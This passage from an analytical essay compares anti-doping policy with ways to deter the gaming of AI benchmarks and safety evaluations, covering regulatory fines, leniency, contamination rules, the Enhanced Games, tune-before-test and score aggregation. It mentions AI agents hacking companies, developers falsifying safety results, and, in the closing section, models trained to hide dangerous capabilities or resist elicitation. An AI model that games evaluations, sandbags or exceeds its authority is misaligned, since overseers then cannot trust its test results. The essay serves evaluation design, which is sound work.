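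A four-year ban would be far harsher for an AI company than for most athletes. A model may sell for only six months, so a developer banned for four years might never catch up. Regulators would hesitate to impose such a ban, and developers would know it. A twelve-month exclusion from the main rankings, like Baidu's, is a more credible threat.

### Fines under European and American law

The European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The European Commission's official text, *Article 101*, requires that the developer acted intentionally or negligently.

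A developer can incur the fine by breaking the Act's rules, giving the Commission misleading information, ignoring measures it has requested or refusing it access to a model, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The rules require developers to document a model's testing and results. Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour. A developer that knowingly gives the Commission a false safety result could therefore be fined. A gamed mathematics score in an advertisement wouldn't necessarily break these rules, though consumer law might apply. The maximum fine for misleading national authorities is lower, at €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, according to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XII*.

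The Commission may soon use its powers in a case that isn't about evaluation scores. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that investigations into the two companies could open in December, after their agents hacked Hugging Face and three other firms. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the hacks.

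California's SB 53 deals more directly with safety claims by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. In the earlier example of a false safety pass, the developer gained $20 million, so a single fine of that size wouldn't deter it even if detection were certain. New York's RAISE Act will allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

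American authorities have used general consumer law against inflated accuracy figures in advertising. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. In independent testing, it was 53% accurate on general text. In 2024 the attorney general of Texas settled with Pieces Technologies over the very low error rates it claimed for its hospital software. Both companies had to change their conduct, but neither paid a fine.

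Those cases involved specialised products. By the end of 2025, no authority had publicly fined a leading developer for gaming a benchmark or a safety evaluation. Securities law could also apply if a false score misleads investors. In 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for exaggerating their use of AI, but that case didn't involve test scores. A prosecutor would have to show that the score was false or misleading, which is hard when the developer did achieve it by training for the test.

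### Leniency for informants

The people who can best prove gaming are often those who took part in it. The anti-doping Code lets an agency suspend up to three-quarters of an athlete's ban if the athlete helps expose someone else, so a four-year ban can shrink to one year. In exceptional cases, WADA can agree to waive the entire ban. It prioritizes information about corrupt laboratories, public officials and drugs that are hard to detect.

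An athlete who reveals a new way of evading tests, but can't name anyone else, can have up to 15% of their ban suspended. Someone who admits the charge and accepts the penalty within 20 days normally gets a quarter off their ban. Retaliating against a person who reports doping in good faith is itself a violation and carries a ban of two years to life.

AI organisers could borrow the 15% rule for developers that explain how they fooled a contamination detector. But reducing the company's penalty doesn't protect an engineer who reports the cheating. Baidu gave engineers a confidential panel to consult and warned that anyone who took part in misconduct without consulting it could lose their job, even if a supervisor had ordered the misconduct. This encourages engineers to report early, but gives those who have already taken part a reason to keep quiet.

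Rewarding whistleblowers could help more. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered. The Act might already apply if a developer knowingly used a false test result to win a government contract.

### Strict liability for contamination

A strict rule would annul any score affected by leaked test questions, whether or not the developer knew about the leak. The main argument for it is that the score is wrong either way. A rule that required proof of intent would reward developers for not checking their training data for test questions. Rivals also deserve an accurate ranking, even if the developer with the affected score did nothing wrong.

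The objection that strict liability is unfair is strongest when the penalty goes beyond invalidating the score, such as a ban or fine. Contamination can be accidental, and a malicious rival could cause it by spreading test questions online. Strict liability could also penalize honest developers that publish their training data more often than secretive ones, because anyone can search published data for test questions. Those honest developers might respond by publishing less.

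Anti-doping rules partly answer this by treating the loss of a result separately from the ban. A benchmark's organiser could likewise remove a score whenever contamination materially affects it, and fine only developers that were careless or dishonest. It could fine deliberate gaming more heavily than recklessness. Most athletes consulted on the new Code favoured such a distinction for bans, according to the *2027 World Anti-Doping Code and International Standards Implementation Guide*, but the Code's definition of "intentional" still covers both deliberate and reckless conduct.

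Even strict annulment might not persuade developers to search their data for contamination. Suppose a search costs $500,000 and reduces the chance of serious contamination from 50% to 10%. Losing the score would cost the developer $5 million, but auditors detect only 20% of contaminated scores. The search saves an expected $400,000 (40% × 20% × $5 million), $100,000 less than it costs.

Requiring developers to search for leaked questions and disclose the results would work better here. The organiser could refuse to list any score without a report on how the developer searched, what it found and how the model did on the questions that hadn't leaked. A missing report is easy to see, so a developer that skipped the search would be certain to lose the $5 million.

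A developer could still satisfy the duty to search by using a method designed to find nothing, such as one that looks only for exact copies and misses reworded questions. The organiser would have to specify the method and repeat some searches itself, on the developer's premises if the data are secret. It could then annul a score for contamination that the developer had missed despite searching honestly, and fine the developer only for falsifying the report or ignoring what it found.

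## Letting everyone prepare: the Enhanced Games and tune-before-test

A fine deters gaming only if somebody can detect the gaming. An organiser could remove the need for detection by permitting gaming, or by giving every competitor so much preparation that a little more makes hardly any difference. Athletes competed under the first arrangement at the Enhanced Games in Las Vegas in May 2026, and AI researchers have worked out a theory of the second.

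### The case for supervised doping

In *Current anti-doping policy*, Kayser, Mauron and Miah (2007) argue that athletes should be able to dope under medical supervision. They point out that sport is already unfair. The Finnish skier Eero Mäntyranta, an Olympic champion in 1964, came from a family with a mutation that gave him more haemoglobin than the average man, much as EPO would. Testing adds another inequality because it mainly catches athletes without expert help. At the 2004 Athens Games, some athletes from countries with less advanced sports medicine were still using stanozolol, an old steroid that laboratories could easily detect. Others had used THG, a new steroid that testers could identify only after someone anonymously left a syringe of it at a Los Angeles laboratory in 2003.

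They also argue that the ban makes doping more dangerous, because athletes who dope in secret may share needles and go without a doctor. They want athletes to use drugs or doses developed for them, which would need their own trials, rather than take existing medicines as they please. Oxford Martin School's *Permit Doping So We Can Monitor It* (2012) adds that it is hard to enjoy a race without knowing who is clean.

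Supervised doping would still need limits. A commentary in Medical Xpress (2015) proposes checking whether an athlete's testosterone and haematocrit are at safe levels, however they got there. Cycling's 50% haematocrit limit worked roughly like this, and riders adjusted their doses to stay just under it. Runner's World's *Should Doping Be Legalised?* objects that athletes will try to get past any limit, and that raising the limit only makes getting past it more dangerous. Sport would therefore have to keep its testers, as Wiesing (2011) also concludes in *Should performance-enhancing drugs in sport be legalized under medical supervision?*

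Allowing doping also leaves the basic dilemma in place, since an athlete who abstains alone still loses. Wiesing warns that anyone who wanted to compete, including children and teenagers, would have to accept avoidable health risks. Supporters of doping reply that athletes already have unequal coaches and equipment. But Demas (2026) points out in *Watching risk* that a poor coach only leaves an athlete less prepared, whereas athletes in a doped field must accept possibly irreversible harm to compete.

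Doctors also know too little to say which doses are safe. According to the University of Birmingham's *Harm Reduction in the Enhanced Games*, users commonly combine several drugs, and there is hardly any human data on some of the newer ones. Kayser and colleagues are probably right that a ban makes doping riskier for those who dope anyway, but allowing it would also lead more athletes to dope. If supervision halved the risk to each user and the share of athletes who doped rose from 20% to 80%, the total harm would double.

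### One record in Las Vegas

The Australian entrepreneur Aron D'Souza founded the Enhanced Games in 2023 and said they would "break world records", according to Bangor University (2026). The first event took place on 24 May 2026, with swimming, sprinting and weightlifting. Muller (2026), in *Enhanced Games*, reports the organisers' figure that 38 of the 42 athletes had taken banned substances under medical supervision over eight weeks. Nine in ten had used testosterone, according to Marathon Handbook's *Nine in Ten Enhanced Games Athletes Used Testosterone*, and 41% had used EPO, according to SwimSwam's *Enhanced Games Releases PED Usage Data Ahead of Inaugural Competition*. The company said it limited its trial to substances that were legal under US drug rules.

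Winning an event paid $250,000, and beating a world record paid another $1 million. Only the Greek swimmer Kristian Gkolomeev earned the bonus. He swam 50 metres freestyle in 20.81 seconds, 0.07 faster than the official record, in a type of swimsuit that the Olympics banned long ago. *Enhanced Games 2026* (Mata, 2026) lists the results of eight swimming finals beside the official records. The winners of the other seven were between 0.2% and 4.8% slower than the record.

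Front Office Sports' *Clean Athletes Stole the Show at the Enhanced Games* (2026) reports that the winners of both 100-metre sprints and the men's 50-metre backstroke said they had taken no drugs. If the organisers' count is right, they were three of only four athletes who competed without drugs.

The results don't show that the drugs are ineffective. Most races had four or six competitors, the doping had lasted only eight weeks, and nobody had assigned the drugs at random. Demas notes that the three undoped winners abstained to stay eligible for the Olympics, so they may have been the athletes with the best prospects elsewhere. The event also produced 13 personal bests.

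The Games provide better evidence about openness. The company published totals for the whole group but said it would not reveal what each athlete had taken. Spectators could therefore tell that most of the field was doped, but not what a particular winner had used or how much. The drug diary that Bird and Wagner proposed would have required those records. Evidence on safety will take longer, because five years of health monitoring have only just begun.

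Edgeman (2026), in *Enhanced Group Bets on Live Entertainment With Deal for 77% Stake*, reports that the organisers plan to shorten the next event from six hours to three, with fewer athletes and lower prizes.

### Giving every model the same practice

Benchmark organisers can give every model the same extra training before testing it. Sport has no acceptable equivalent, because giving every sprinter the same dose of steroids would put their health at risk. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave 56 models the same extra training, most of the newer models' lead disappeared.

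Tune-before-test makes the extra training part of the benchmark. The organiser trains every model on the same examples of the task, then scores it on separate questions. Zhang and colleagues proposed the method in 2025 and found that it made model rankings agree much more across benchmarks.

Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, study how this changes what developers do. The benchmark's designer moves first and announces how much training, t, it will give every model. Developers then decide, all at the same time, how much training on the task, e, to add themselves. A model of underlying quality q gets the score v(q, t + e), and its developer's payoff is

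R(rank) − c(e)

Here R is the value of the model's place in the ranking and c is the cost of the developer's own training. Developers know the quality of one another's models, but the designer doesn't. In an ordinary benchmark, t is zero.

The results depend on a few assumptions. With equal training, a better model always scores higher. Extra training helps less and less, and scores eventually level off. The amount of extra training a worse model needs to match a better one doesn't shrink as the target score rises. Each additional step of training takes at least as many resources as the one before.

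### A contest that never settles

Suppose model A would score 80 without special training and model B would score 79. Each extra point costs $1 million, and first place is worth $10 million more than second. If neither developer trains for the test, B can take first place for just over $1 million. A could prevent this by spending $9 million to reach 89, because B would then have to spend more than $10 million to overtake it. So B spends nothing. But A is now wasting $9 million, and if it stops spending, B can again take first place for just over $1 million.

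No pair of fixed choices is stable here. In the earlier example with two equal developers, gaming by both was stable because each could choose only whether to game, not how much.

Chen and colleagues prove that a contest like this has no equilibrium in fixed choices if, anywhere in the ranking, the reward for moving up one place outweighs the effort needed to overtake the next model. (Two sentences in the paper attribute this to small differences in reward, but the theorem and its proof clearly concern large ones.) This condition is most likely to hold on benchmarks where the leading models have nearly the same score, because overtaking takes little effort.

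They also prove that only one equilibrium is possible, in which nobody trains for the test and the ranking follows quality. A better model can reach any given score with less training, so in equilibrium a worse model can't rank above it. The weakest model therefore comes last, and its developer spends nothing because spending wouldn't change its place. The next developer up then doesn't need to spend to stay ahead, and the same reasoning applies to each developer above it. This equilibrium exists if, at every place, overtaking costs at least as much as it gains. The designer can ensure this by increasing t, the training that every model receives.

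The theorem doesn't cover developers who choose at random. They might still reach an equilibrium, as the favourite and the underdog did in Berentsen's doping model. The theorem also depends on a sudden jump in reward when one model passes another. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, developers care about how often they beat their rivals. That rate changes gradually, and a stable outcome exists if the returns on extra investment diminish enough.

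### Why equal practice makes overtaking expensive

A simple curve shows how the method works. Suppose a model's score after n steps of training on the task is

a + log₂(1 + n)

so that each doubling of training adds about one point. Model A starts at 73 and model B at 70. B needs about eight times as much training as A to draw level.

| Steps given to both models | A's score | B's score | Extra steps B needs to draw level |
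|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.0 | 70.0 | 7 |
| 100 | 79.7 | 76.7 | 707 |
| 3,000 | 84.6 | 81.6 | 21,007 |

B is three points behind in every row, but making up those points becomes far harder. If B's developer had secretly trained it for seven steps before the test, B would have drawn level on an ordinary benchmark. The same preparation adds only 0.003 points after both models receive another 3,000 steps.

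Chen and colleagues measured real curves with five of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which range from 0.5 billion to 14 billion weights. They used size as a stand-in for quality and trained the models on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Without tuning, 18 extra steps would have been enough to change the ranking, but after 3,000 steps of tuning, changing it would have taken at least 384,668 more.

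This is about seven times the increase the simple curve would predict, probably because the better models also learned more from each step. The researchers trained for at most 3,000 steps and got the figure of 384,668 by extending their fitted curves to more than 100 times that length, so the exact number means little. The five models also came from one family and had similar earlier training, while rival developers' models can differ in many other ways.

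A large number of steps may still be cheap. Each step used eight examples, so 384,668 steps would need about three million examples, or about 150 million tokens at 50 tokens per example. Training the largest of the five models on them would take a single modern AI chip less than a day and probably cost under $100. Having another model write the examples, at $10 per million tokens, would cost about $1,500. A developer with $10 million at stake would readily pay that. Tuning is a much stronger defence when it brings models close to their limits, because a weaker model may then be unable to catch up however much its developer spends.

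The paper also estimates that about four steps of tuning could stabilise the ranking if a higher place were worth 1,000 steps of training to a developer. The estimate omits a constant factor of unknown size, so it isn't a reliable guide to how much tuning a real benchmark needs.

### How many tests a developer has to train on

Organisers can also make gaming harder by changing how they combine scores. Many benchmarks consist of several tests, and most organisers average the results. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* calculates how many of the tests a developer would have to train on to reach first place under each of four rules for combining scores. It assumes that training on a test gives a perfect score on that test and doesn't affect scores on the others.

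Mean win rate is the share of models that a model matches or beats on each test, averaged across tests. Pairwise majority gives first place to a model that does at least as well as each rival on at least half the tests. The table gives the number of tests for a typical model on two benchmarks, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks).

| Rule for combining scores | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
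|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

Averages are easy to game because one large gain can make up for many small deficits. Suppose one model leads a rival by five points on each of ten subjects, and the rival scores 45% on one of them. If the rival trains on that subject and scores 100%, it gains 55 points, enough to overcome its total deficit of 50. But it still loses on the other nine subjects, so it would be far behind if the models were ranked by the number of subjects they win.

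Models already near the top matter more than the typical model because they have the most to gain. On MMLU, if the organiser ranked models by their averages, three of the 22 (14%) could come first by training on five subjects or fewer, including one that was already first. Under mean win rate or pairwise majority, only the existing leader could do so. On BIG-Bench Hard, 0.33% of models could come first this way under pairwise majority, compared with 0.49% under mean win rate.

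Under mean win rate, finding the set of tests that takes the least effort to train on is also computationally hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. This offers little protection in practice, because the researchers solved the problem exactly for both benchmarks.

Each rule has drawbacks. Under mean win rate, adding or removing other models can change which model ranks first, which could give developers a new reason to enter copies. HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, switched from mean win rate to average scores in 2025, partly because rankings depended on which models were included. Pairwise majority can produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, although neither benchmark had such a cycle at the top of its ranking.

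The figures assume that training on one test doesn't help with the others. That is reasonable for leaked answers, but not for general practice at multiple choice, which could raise scores on all 57 MMLU subjects at once. Tune-before-test deals better with such practice because it gives every model the same amount.

### Closed models, cost and leaked answers

An organiser can tune a model itself if the weights are public. With a closed model, it has to use the developer's training service, let the developer do the tuning, or work on the developer's premises. A developer that did its own tuning could secretly use better examples or extra training steps, so the organiser would need someone present or a reliable record of the training. Some closed models might also respond badly to the standard method. For example, a model trained to reason at length before answering could get worse if the organiser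 tuned it on short answers.

The cost of tuning grows with the number of models and benchmarks. If each tuning run costs $2,000, ranking 50 models on 20 benchmarks would cost $2 million. Tuning only the top ten models would cut that to $400,000, but it could miss a good model that ranked too low to qualify because its developer had not specially prepared it.

Tune-before-test also doesn't remove the advantage of leaked answers. A model that has memorised the test questions may still retain them after tuning, while other models have trained only on different questions. Giving every model the real questions would remove the advantage, but the test would mainly measure memorisation. The organiser still needs fresh or secret questions, such as those in the randomised private tests that Truong and colleagues studied.

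Chen and colleagues acknowledge that tuning can blur the difference between what a model can already do and how well it adapts. A company that plans to train a model on its own documents may care more about how well it adapts. Someone who will use the model without further training also needs the ordinary score, so organisers could publish both.

### Why it would ruin many safety tests

Giving every model the same practice would defeat the purpose of most tests of behaviour. If an evaluator trained every model to decline blackmail in scenarios like those in the test, nearly all might pass. Their results would then reflect that training and be poor evidence about the models that customers use. Anthropic got a misleading pass of this kind when it trained Claude on cases similar to the test.

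Tests of dangerous capabilities are different, because the evaluator wants to know the most a model can do. Extra training on a hacking task can bring out ability that poor instructions would miss, and may undo a developer's attempt to hide it. The theorem's guarantee doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that developers want high scores and that their own training raises them. A developer could train its model to resist the tuning, and an evaluator that tuned the model too little would still get a falsely low score.

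The tuned copy could also be more dangerous than the model on sale, so the evaluator should keep it on secure computers and delete it after the test. Later testers could recreate it from an archived copy of the original model and the same training examples.
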